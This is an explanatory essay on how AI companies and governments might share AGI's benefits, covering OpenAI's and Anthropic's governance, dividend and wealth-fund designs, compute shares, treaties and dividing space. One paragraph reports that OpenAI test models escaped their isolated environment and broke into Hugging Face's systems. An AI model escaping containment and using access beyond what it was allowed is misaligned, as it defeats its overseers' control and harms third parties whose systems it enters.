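On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to fire him. But employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

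The dispute tested whether the board's legal control was enough when the staff could resign and the investors could withhold money. It was about Altman's honesty with the board, so it didn't directly test the promise to share AGI's benefits. But a board that tried to give away a windfall might meet the same resistance, because employees who own shares would lose part of their wealth.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were its own. It has said that its safety committee will oversee the investigation. The group Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff, and could not establish whether it knew about earlier incidents. The group rates OpenAI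 as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions.

OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, which could bring more pressure. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic, which began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation but was never a charity. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company's directors must balance that purpose, the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people its conduct affects, but this duty doesn't specify how much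 the public should receive.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and that each owns about 240 million. It also reports that the company has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These figures imply that the company has about 17 billion shares and that the founders' pledges cover 1.34 billion of them, or 8%. Together, the pledges and the fund make up about 13% of the company, half the share that OpenAI's foundation received.

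The pledges are generous, but they cover only the seven founders' own wealth. The other owners owe nothing under them, however large Anthropic's profits become. A pledge to give shares away also doesn't guarantee universal benefit, because a founder could keep it by giving everything to one Californian university. The founders could also gain influence from choosing the recipients, as executives could under a windfall clause that let them direct the money.

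Giving away the shares would not cost the founders control, because Anthropic separates votes from money.

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
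| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

A founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the single Class F share votes. If a majority of the founders can't agree, that share's votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares.

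### Who controls Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, with one place vacant, and chooses four of the seven directors. The founders' vote decides the other three. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes an exception for one particular seat among the trust's four. If the trust appoints a director to that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. The trust and the founders therefore each control three seats outright, and employees may decide who gets the seventh. This helps explain why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

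Anthropic created the trust to help directors balance profit against the public interest at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial stake in it. Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Public shareholders who want faster profits can't outvote the founders, but neither can shareholders who want Anthropic to share more of its profits with the world.

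The founders lose voting control once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, and the trustees elect their own successors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. The chair runs a global health charity, and that experience may be relevant if the trust ever has to decide how to help poor countries.

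Outsiders can't fully determine who can change the arrangement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written shortly before the listing, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the trust. But the agreement that governs the trust is not public, and loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

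The trust has not yet had a public confrontation like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff sided with their chief executive. If the trust tried to stop a very profitable product, employees whose savings depended on the share price might cast the deciding vote on a director.

### What the intended beneficiaries can do

Suppose both companies earn a windfall and share none of it, and Cara, the farmer in the earlier example, wants to object. She can complain about OpenAI to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could investigate or sue, but she can't make them act. She also can't vote for Delaware's attorney general, who represents all of humanity but is elected by voters in a state of about a million people. Nor can she sue under California's memorandum, because only OpenAI and California's attorney general are parties to it.

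Cara has even fewer options against Anthropic. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, so she can't sue as a beneficiary. The company and some long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, but they might gain from a breach.

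Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations doesn't help Cara either. Directors owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the company's public purpose, and only stockholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests. In a listed company as large as Anthropic, those stockholders would together need to hold $2 million of shares. If a founder abandoned the 80% pledge, Cara would have no contract to enforce. A charity might have one, but only if the founder had made a binding promise to it.

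A drafter could better protect people like Cara by appointing an independent representative for all recipients, who can sue and has a legal budget that the company funds before any windfall. The company should need the representative's consent to weaken the promise, and the old terms should stay in force during a dispute. The company should also hand over shares when it signs, as with a windfall clause.

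Even if a promise is binding, the amount matters. Suppose OpenAI's foundation had a binding duty to divide 5% of its assets equally among all living people each year. If it had $200 billion in assets, it would pay each person $1.20 a year. If its stake grew to $13 trillion, as in the last row of the cap and stake comparison, it would pay each person about $78 a year.

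## Giving every person income or ownership

A promise to share must also specify what each person gets, which could be cash, a claim on a public fund, shares in their own name, computing power, or only the right to invest. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort such proposals by how much control they give people over capital. Capital here means the companies, machines and buildings that would earn most of the world's income if AI did most of the work. Control matters because it makes a person's share harder to take away.

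The table compares five designs. The host country is the one where the AI companies have their headquarters.

| Design | What each person holds | Who could take it away | People outside the host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | A claim to regular payments | Whoever pays them | Included only if the law or contract names them |
| Public wealth fund | A claim to part of the returns on shares that the state owns | The legislature | Usually excluded |
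| Individual capital | Shares in their own name | The state, or a buyer if they sell | Included only if they are given shares |
| Equal computing power | A right to use or sell some AI output | Whoever runs the data centres | Included in one version |
| Open global investment | Whatever shares they can afford | The host government | Free to buy, but given nothing |

### Cash dividends

A universal basic income pays everyone cash at regular intervals. It is the simplest design and lets people decide how to spend the money, including whether to buy shares. In a trial that Sam Altman helped fund, researchers gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month from 2020 to 2023. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group that got $50 a month, so the money didn't lead most of them to give up work.

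No trial can show whether a government would keep paying for generations. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that it might stop. Democracy and the welfare state grew up after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because the rich needed workers, and workers in cities could organise strikes. If machines did all the work, people living on a basic income could not protect it by going on strike.

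They think this may be too fatalistic, because nearly every rich country already pays large sums to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. That is good evidence about payments to fellow citizens, but the elderly vote, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. Foreigners can't vote for the government that pays them, and rich countries' record on foreign aid is much worse. In 2024 they gave about a third of 1% of national income, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7%, and in 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency. A cash dividend that depends on a yearly budget is therefore least secure for people outside the country that pays it.

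### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and everyone who qualifies gets the same amount. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them around the world.

| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 |
| 1984 | $331 |
| 2000 | $1,964 |
| 2015 | $2,072 |
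| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 | $3,284, including $662 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

Prices more than tripled between 1982 and 2025, so the 2025 dividend bought less than a third as much as the first one.

Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending any of the fund's earnings on the state government. But when oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which would otherwise have been about $2,050 per person. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the money each year and that the governor may veto it, regardless of the formula in the dividend law.

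Mike Dunleavy was elected governor of Alaska in 2018 after promising to restore the full formula for the Permanent Fund dividend, which would have paid each eligible resident about $3,000. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including $130 million for the state university, and opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. That year's dividend was $1,606. Most of what the state now withdraws from the fund pays for public services.

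The fund has lasted because the constitution forbids the legislature to spend its principal. The constitution doesn't protect the dividend, and politicians have cut it whenever they needed money for something else. A drafter should protect the payout formula as strongly as the fund, for example by requiring a vote of the recipients to reduce it. Norway's oil fund avoids this conflict by paying for public services instead of dividends, but its citizens then have no individual payment to defend.

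The dividend doesn't seem to have discouraged work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had no effect on the overall employment rate, though it increased part-time work. But the effects of payments of $1,000 to $3,000 are weak evidence of how people would respond to $40,000.

### Public wealth funds for AI

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed a similar fund for the whole United States. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen.

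Altman estimated that American companies were worth $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within ten years and that a 2.5% tax on them would lower their combined value by 15%, to $136 trillion. The tax would then provide about $13,600 for each of the country's 250 million adults and nothing for anyone outside the country.

OpenAI describes the policy ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund, which Gardels discusses in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quoting the relevant passage. The fund would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth by investing in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide where the initial money comes from, so the proposal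 doesn't specify an amount that OpenAI would owe. The paper focuses on the United States, though The Decoder reports that it also calls for ultimately global solutions.

By July 2026 OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give similar stakes. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes the donations as voluntary and cites industry estimates of 1% to 5%.

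Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require the largest American AI companies to give up 50% of their shares through a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% payout from the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill would also let the fund spend part of that payout on health care, education and housing, so the cash payment could be smaller.

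The amounts shrink once the whole world is included. Paying $1,000 a year to 8.2 billion people, slightly fewer than are alive today, would cost $8.2 trillion a year. A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need $205 trillion to cover that, or about 1.75 times world output in 2025.

The leading AI companies are worth far less than that. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The Sanders estimate implies that the companies his bill covers are worth about $14 trillion in total. The table uses a 4% payout and an American population of 340 million.

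| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly payment if shared worldwide | Yearly payment if shared among Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the companies in the Sanders bill | $0.7 trillion | $3.40 | $82 |
| All of Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.6 trillion | $13 | $306 |
| 50% of the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $34 | $824 |
| All of the companies in the Sanders bill | $14 trillion | $68 | $1,650 |
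| Enough to pay everyone alive $1,000 | $205 trillion | $1,000 | $24,100 |

OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That would add only about $2 to the worldwide payment in the second row. Even a fund that owned every company in the Sanders bill could not pay everyone $1,000 unless their value rose about fifteenfold. A fund with a 5% stake would need a nearly 300-fold rise, so a promise of 5% is worth little without a windfall.

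The payout rate also affects whether payments keep their value. If the fund's investments earn 4% a year after inflation and it pays out 5%, the payments lose about 1% of their buying power each year, or roughly a fifth after 20 years. A 4% payout would keep up with prices, but each person's payment would still shrink as the population grew.

An advantage of a public fund over a tax on profits, as Trammell and Ho point out, is that a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves, while a government may struggle to tax a company that leaves. The state can also vote its shares. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would use those votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Citizens would influence the companies only through the officials they elect, and foreigners would have no influence. The Congressional Research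 Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer of shares as unconstitutional.

Ownership also gives the state a reason to regulate the companies less strictly. Axios notes that a government holding OpenAI shares would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Voters might also resist a safety rule that cut their dividend. The fund's designers could reduce this conflict by giving it no role in regulation and spreading its investments across many industries.

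Wilkins objects in *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Spreading the investments would also partly address this objection. But a broad American index fund would still be exposed, because eight large technology companies with major AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service. Basing payments on the fund's average value over several years helps more. If a fund keeps the same value for four years and then loses 40%, a payment based on its latest value falls by 40%, but one based on its five-year average falls by only 8% at first. Alaska has used a similar average since 2018.

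A good reason to accept some of this risk is that the fund could pay the most when people need it most. If AI replaces most workers, AI companies may become more valuable just as people lose their wages. This works only if competition doesn't drive down the companies' profits.

### Shares in each person's own name

Under universal basic capital, the state gives people their own shares in companies. They receive dividends directly and may vote at company meetings themselves. A government can cut a public fund's dividend with one budget vote, but to take shares from millions of owners it would have to override property rights that courts already protect. It could still tax the shares heavily.

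Axios reports that donated AI shares might go into Trump accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as savings accounts for American children. Children in other countries get nothing from them. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18.

To produce $1,000 a year at a 4% payout, each person would need shares worth $25,000. The drafter also has to decide whether people may sell them. If Ben, the office worker in the earlier example, sells his shares to pay off a debt and they later rise tenfold, he has given up $10,000 a year. In 1992, Russia gave each citizen a saleable voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for quick cash, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable companies.

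A ban on selling the shares would also have to cover loans secured on them and contracts that sign away future dividends, or lenders would soon find a way around it. But the ban shouldn't force people to stay invested in a single company. A reasonable rule would let owners exchange their shares for a broad mix of investments but not for cash, and would return their holdings to a common pool when they die, so that people born later also get some.

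Why not just give people cash and let them buy shares if they want them? Trammell and Ho offer three reasons:

- People may save too little because they are used to supporting themselves by working.
- Concentrated ownership can harm everyone else, for example if the richest owners use armies of autonomous drones to gain political power.
- The state may be able to buy and manage capital more cheaply than millions of small investors can.

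The second reason matters most here, because a person who sells their shares also weakens their neighbours' protection. But billions of small shareholders would struggle to act together, so a public fund voting as one large owner might restrain a company more effectively. A drafter could combine the two approaches by giving people their own shares and letting them appoint a common representative to vote those shares.

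Trammell and Ho describe a way to give people the most control, in which each person gets some valuable equipment with a switch that could shut it down or even destroy it. People could then turn off machines as workers now go on strike. They present this as an extreme illustration and acknowledge its immense risks. A thief or blackmailer who collected enough switches could stop a hospital or a power grid.

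### Equal shares of computing power

Altman later suggested sharing the machines' output instead of the companies' value. On a podcast in 2024, he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Each person would get a share of the computing power that runs a future AI model and could use it, resell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

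In 2025 he gave an example measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. If the world produced 20 quintillion tokens a year, 12 quintillion could go to the market as usual, and the world's eight billion people could share the other 8 quintillion equally, getting about a billion each. Unlike the 2021 fund, this version includes people in every country.

A yearly allotment of a billion tokens would be worth $10,000 if a million tokens sold for $10, but only $100 if the price fell to 10 cents. Someone who used the tokens to run an AI doctor or engineer would lose nothing, because the tokens could still do the same work. But Cara, the farmer, needs food and land as well as advice, and may have no internet connection, so to her the allotment is worth mainly what she can sell it for.

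A fixed number of tokens would also become a tiny share of the total as output grew. If production rose a thousandfold, everyone's billion tokens combined would fall from 40% of the world's output to 0.04%. Promising a percentage of computing capacity instead would preserve people's relative position. The promise would need to specify access to the best models on sale, because otherwise a company could keep it by providing an obsolete one.

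The data centre's operator can cut off an allotment much more easily than a company can cancel someone's shares. A user who breaks safety rules may deserve to lose access, but the operator could also cut off its critics. The promise should therefore include a right to appeal to an independent body, and to be paid the market value of the allotment while waiting for a decision.

### Open global investment

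*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI and let people and governments worldwide buy their shares. No single country could own more than some high limit, such as 20%. The host government would set safety rules but promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

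He argues that this could be done quickly because it relies on existing property law and stock markets. Foreign governments and influential people would own part of the project, so they would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. Anthropic's listing moved the world somewhat closer to this model, since anyone with access to the American stock market can now buy its shares.

Buying shares in a company such as Anthropic doesn't necessarily give people control of it. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the company's shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

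The main objection is that people without savings can't buy shares. Suppose Ana invests $50,000, Ben invests $5,000 and Cara has nothing to spare. If the shares rise a hundredfold, Ana has $5 million, Ben has $500,000 and Cara has nothing. An Anthropic share cost about $97 at the end of the first day, which is nearly 5% of Cara's yearly income. People who can afford shares pay a price that already reflects what other investors expect the company to earn, so they aren't receiving a gift. The largest gains may go to founders and early investors, some of whom helped to create the risk.

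Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but argues that poor people would probably have even less influence over a secret government project or a privately held company. He compares the models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake.

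This is a fair reply to proposals for nationalisation in the name of inclusiveness, but a weak one to proposals for a worldwide dividend, which would score 0. The measure also doesn't show who gains. A poor American would do far better under the nationalised project, while a poor farmer elsewhere would get nothing from either. Bostrom adds that governments would tax part of the profits and spend the money on their citizens, but countries whose residents owned the most shares would probably collect the most tax.

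His other suggestion is that governments, charities and religious organisations buy shares for people who can't afford them. Buying $100 worth for each of the world's 800 million poorest people would cost $80 billion, about as much as Anthropic raised when it listed. At a 4% payout, each person would receive $4 a year. A company could do more by giving shares away. If Anthropic had put a tenth of its shares into a trust for everyone alive, each person would have held about $21 worth after the first day, or $2,100 worth if the price later rose a hundredfold. A drafter who adopts open investment should also include a gift of shares, because the right to invest does not by itself benefit everyone.

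Foreign investors would also need protection from the host government. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and perhaps giving foreign governments a shared way to shut down those in the host country. For instance, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them sent regular approval. Six countries would have to refuse approval to stop the project. This would make seizure less attractive to the host government, but it would protect shareholders' property, not the claims of people who own no shares.

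### Sharing between countries

States could also share benefits with one another. GovAI's 2025 report on international benefit sharing distinguishes between sharing money, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build and run them, such as chips and energy. Money is the easiest to pass on to individuals. Access can help a country's schools and hospitals, but a supplier can withdraw it during a dispute. Chips and power stations on a country's own territory give it the most independence, although it may still need foreign parts and software.

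Intelsat, which states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is an encouraging precedent for sharing access. Members invested in the system, earned a return and generally had votes in proportion to their investment and use. The American member began with 61% of the shares, and its influence declined as other countries' shares grew. Poor countries had little weight in those votes, but Bostrom notes that a second body gave every country one vote. Intelsat also charged all users the same rate for the same type of service, so a country could benefit without owning much. The Soviet Union and its allies still built a competing system, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

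The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) is more ambitious. It declares minerals beneath the international seabed to be the common heritage of mankind and requires states to share the benefits equitably. Companies that want to mine there must generally offer an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated value. An international authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. A similar rule for computing power could require a company to divide its capacity into two equal parts and let the recipients choose one, so that it couldn't give them only its worst chips.

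The convention also sets specific payment rates for oil, gas and minerals that a country extracts from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Payments begin in the sixth year of production at 1% of the value or volume produced and rise by one percentage point a year to 7%. Developing countries that import the mineral concerned are exempt.

But rich countries objected to the mining rules, and a 1994 agreement removed the limits on production and the duty to transfer technology. The United States still didn't join. By 2025 the authority had not approved any commercial mining, so there were no mining profits to share. By then, President Trump had ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law instead. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if the country that hosts the leading companies stays out, which is a good reason to ask those companies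 to hand over shares before the treaty is finished.

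## Dividing the resources of space into equal shares

The Law of the Sea Convention set rules for sharing seabed minerals before anyone had mined them commercially. Some authors would do the same with the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. They want to give every living person an equal share before anyone can reach it.

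### Why divide space before anyone reaches it

If nobody divides space in advance, the first to arrive will probably keep it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *How to Make the Future Better* that a country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so a company that captured 1% of the Sun's light would have about 20 million times the solar energy that the Earth receives.

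A free-for-all could also destroy part of what people were competing for. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes settlers using up the energy of stars to make their probes slightly faster than anyone else's. Getting a probe from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy, and the probe arrives less than 1% sooner. That only makes sense if the first probe to reach a galaxy wins it for its owner. How much energy they would waste is very uncertain, because nobody knows how quickly a civilisation could harvest a star.

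Dividing resources early also has drawbacks. *Splitting the sun equally* points out that if a company collected 1% or even 10% of the Sun's unused light, almost everyone would benefit at first, since whatever it sold would become extremely cheap. Legal obstacles could delay that benefit. A treaty could avoid the delay by settling everyone's shares now but charging nobody until someone took more than a stated fraction of the total.

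Nobody can grant legal title to stars today. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, and governments disagree about what private companies may own there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on a legal framework for such claims.

Merely announcing a rule for dividing space could start a scramble, because people would try to increase their shares under it. Dividing by wealth would reward getting rich quickly, and dividing equally per person would reward having more children or, for digital minds, making copies. Counting only people who were alive on some past date would remove the incentive to add people, but it would leave out everyone born later.

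### AI 2040's dividend and its plan for space

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains one of the few detailed plans for space. It is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The team puts the chance of something like this happening at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

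Only 8% of Americans in the story still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. Governments limit the total amount of computing power, companies trade permits to use it, and the proceeds pay for a citizen's dividend. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan pegs the dividend to computing power because the prices of most other things fall so fast. The dividend rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

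Those figures are hard to interpret. The dividend doubles six times in two years, although Rodriguez and Cox report that countries cap economic growth at one doubling a year. The dividend would therefore have to take a rapidly growing share of output, unless the increase mostly reflects an adjustment for falling prices. Paying $1.6 million to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $13 quadrillion a year, about 112 times world output in 2025. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s.

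It is also unclear whether people outside the United States get the same payment. Alexander writes that other countries receive data centres, access to the AIs and a share of future AI wealth, but does not specify the size of that share. A promise based on this idea would need to define who gets paid and how computing power is converted into money. Pegging the dividend to computing capacity is useful because a fixed number of tokens would lose value over time.

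The plan for space appears in an epilogue and in a supplement that the project's website files under speculative analysis. Alexander reports that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would be put off by a discussion of which kind of auction to use for galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical reply posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, describes the main features:

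- Everyone receives claims on resources in space.
- People may sell their claims for assets on Earth, so the rich end up with far more of space than the poor.
- The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- It also considers releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.
- The epilogue mentions a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically.

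If 1% of the world's people qualified for the altruists' 10%, and everyone shared the other 90% equally, each altruist would receive about 12 times as much as anyone else. The objection in the LessWrong reply is that people would learn to meet the test without being any more altruistic. With a prize that large they would try, and the judges would become some of the most powerful people in history. A smaller bonus would attract less cheating but also do less to encourage good behaviour.

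### How large an equal share would be

Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars are reachable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies could be colonised, while *If stars were given out today* uses 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars in each. The table divides each estimate among 8.2 billion people, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

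| Estimate of what is reachable | Stars | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues, low | 10<sup>18</sup> | 120 million |
| Bostrom and colleagues, high | 10<sup>20</sup> | 12 billion |
| 4 billion galaxies | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 49 billion (about half a galaxy) |
| 20 billion galaxies | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 240 billion (about 2.4 galaxies) |

The largest estimate of each person's share is 2,000 times the smallest, so nobody could responsibly promise each person a galaxy. A promise of one part in 8.2 billion of whatever turns out to be reachable would hold under any of these estimates.

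*If stars were given out today* also calculates how many stars people would receive if the stars were divided in proportion to present wealth. With world wealth at $450 trillion, people would receive about 4.4 million stars for each dollar they own.

| Present wealth | Stars if divided by wealth | Stars if divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4.4 billion | 240 billion |
| $55,000 (about the world average) | 240 billion | 240 billion |
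| $1 million | 4.4 trillion | 240 billion |
| $100 billion | 440 quadrillion | 240 billion |

Someone like Cara, the farmer in the earlier example, might own $1,000 worth of goods. She would get about 55 times as much from an equal division as from a division by wealth. The person with $100 billion would get over four million galaxies from a division by wealth and fewer than three from an equal division.

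### Equal in number or equal in value

Two shares with the same number of stars may differ greatly in their usefulness to their owners, depending on how far away the stars are. A nearby star could supply energy to someone on Earth within a few years or decades. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so anyone who sent a probe there would wait at least five million years for a reply. Someone who intends to stay at home and live for a thousand years can't benefit personally from Andromeda.

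The simplest way to divide space equally is to give every person the same fraction of every region, so that nobody has to decide what a distant galaxy is worth compared with a near one. But 8.2 billion people would then own each star together, and somebody would have to manage it for them.

An auction could give people separate holdings that they regard as equally good. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed one in which everyone starts with the same number of tokens and bids until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. Suppose Cara values a nearby star at 80 and a distant galaxy at 20, while Ben, who wants to found a remote colony, values them at 30 and 70. If they drew lots, each would get something they value at 50 on average. In an auction, Cara would get the star, which she values at 80, and Ben would get the galaxy, which he values at 70.

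The tokens have to be separate from ordinary money. If people could bid in dollars, Ana would outbid the other two for anything all three wanted, and the auction would divide the resources by wealth again. People would also need reliable advice about what they were bidding for, since almost nobody today could tell a valuable galaxy from a poor one.

### All at once or in stages

Distributing space in stages lets people correct mistakes and reserves a share for those born later. If 10% is divided equally today, each living person gets about 12 million stars by the lowest estimate, and 90% remains for people who may understand much better how to divide it.

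The release schedule affects how much there is to share, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, a delay of a thousand years would lose only about 0.00002% of the total. But if the intervals kept growing tenfold, the tenth release would come after ten billion years, and a delay that long would lose a great deal. A trustee could avoid most of this loss by sending probes to secure the resources long before anyone decided who should have them.

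*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* offers another schedule, based on distance. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and some future competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. The first shell contains something like ten million stars, so about 800 people would share each star. It would take about 2,500 rounds to reach Andromeda and some 16 million to reach the most distant accessible galaxies. The early rounds would give people much less than they might expect from a promise to share the universe, though even a small part of a star's energy output is enormous by today's standards.

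A competition would also favour whoever did best in earlier rounds. According to the reply, people might use the resources they already hold to enhance themselves, so later rounds would need some adjustment to stay fair. Equal shares in every round would be simpler but would still leave the problem of copies, which a commenter raises under the post. In the reply, a person's clones count as part of the same person, which resembles the rule of splitting one share among all copies.

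### The case against letting people sell

The main objection in *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* is that an equal division won't stay equal if people can sell their shares. Whoever is rich when superintelligence arrives can buy other people's galaxies, so ownership of the universe would come to reflect how wealth was distributed in that one decade.

How much of space the rich could buy depends on the price of a share, and they could buy most of it only if most people sold cheaply. If the whole cosmic endowment had a market value of 1% of today's wealth, or $4.5 trillion, one person's equal share would sell for about $550. Someone with $100 billion could then buy the shares of 182 million people, which is 2.2% of the total. If space were worth as much as all present wealth, each share would cost about $55,000 and the same fortune would buy 0.02%.

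Poor people would be under the most pressure to sell. Cara earns $2,000 a year, so $550 is more than three months' income. If she already received AI 2040's initial dividend of $25,000, it would be about eight days' income. That is a good reason to start paying a dividend well before anyone may sell, which would help poor owners more than a waiting period alone.

According to the reply, resources would buy years of life as well as luxuries, as in Bostrom's example of the digital minds. The reply argues that a person with one galaxy would in effect be sentenced to die about 1,000 times sooner than someone with 1,000 galaxies, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when superintelligence arrived.

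This argument is weaker for anyone who wants to remain roughly human. A star like the Sun gives off enough energy over its lifetime to run one human brain for about 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> years, and the smallest equal share in the table contains 120 million stars. Matter may not last long enough for anyone to use that much energy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that protons might decay, and experiments so far show only that they typically last at least about 10<sup>34</sup> years. The extra galaxies would matter more to someone who wanted a vastly larger or faster mind, or wanted to support a great many other people.

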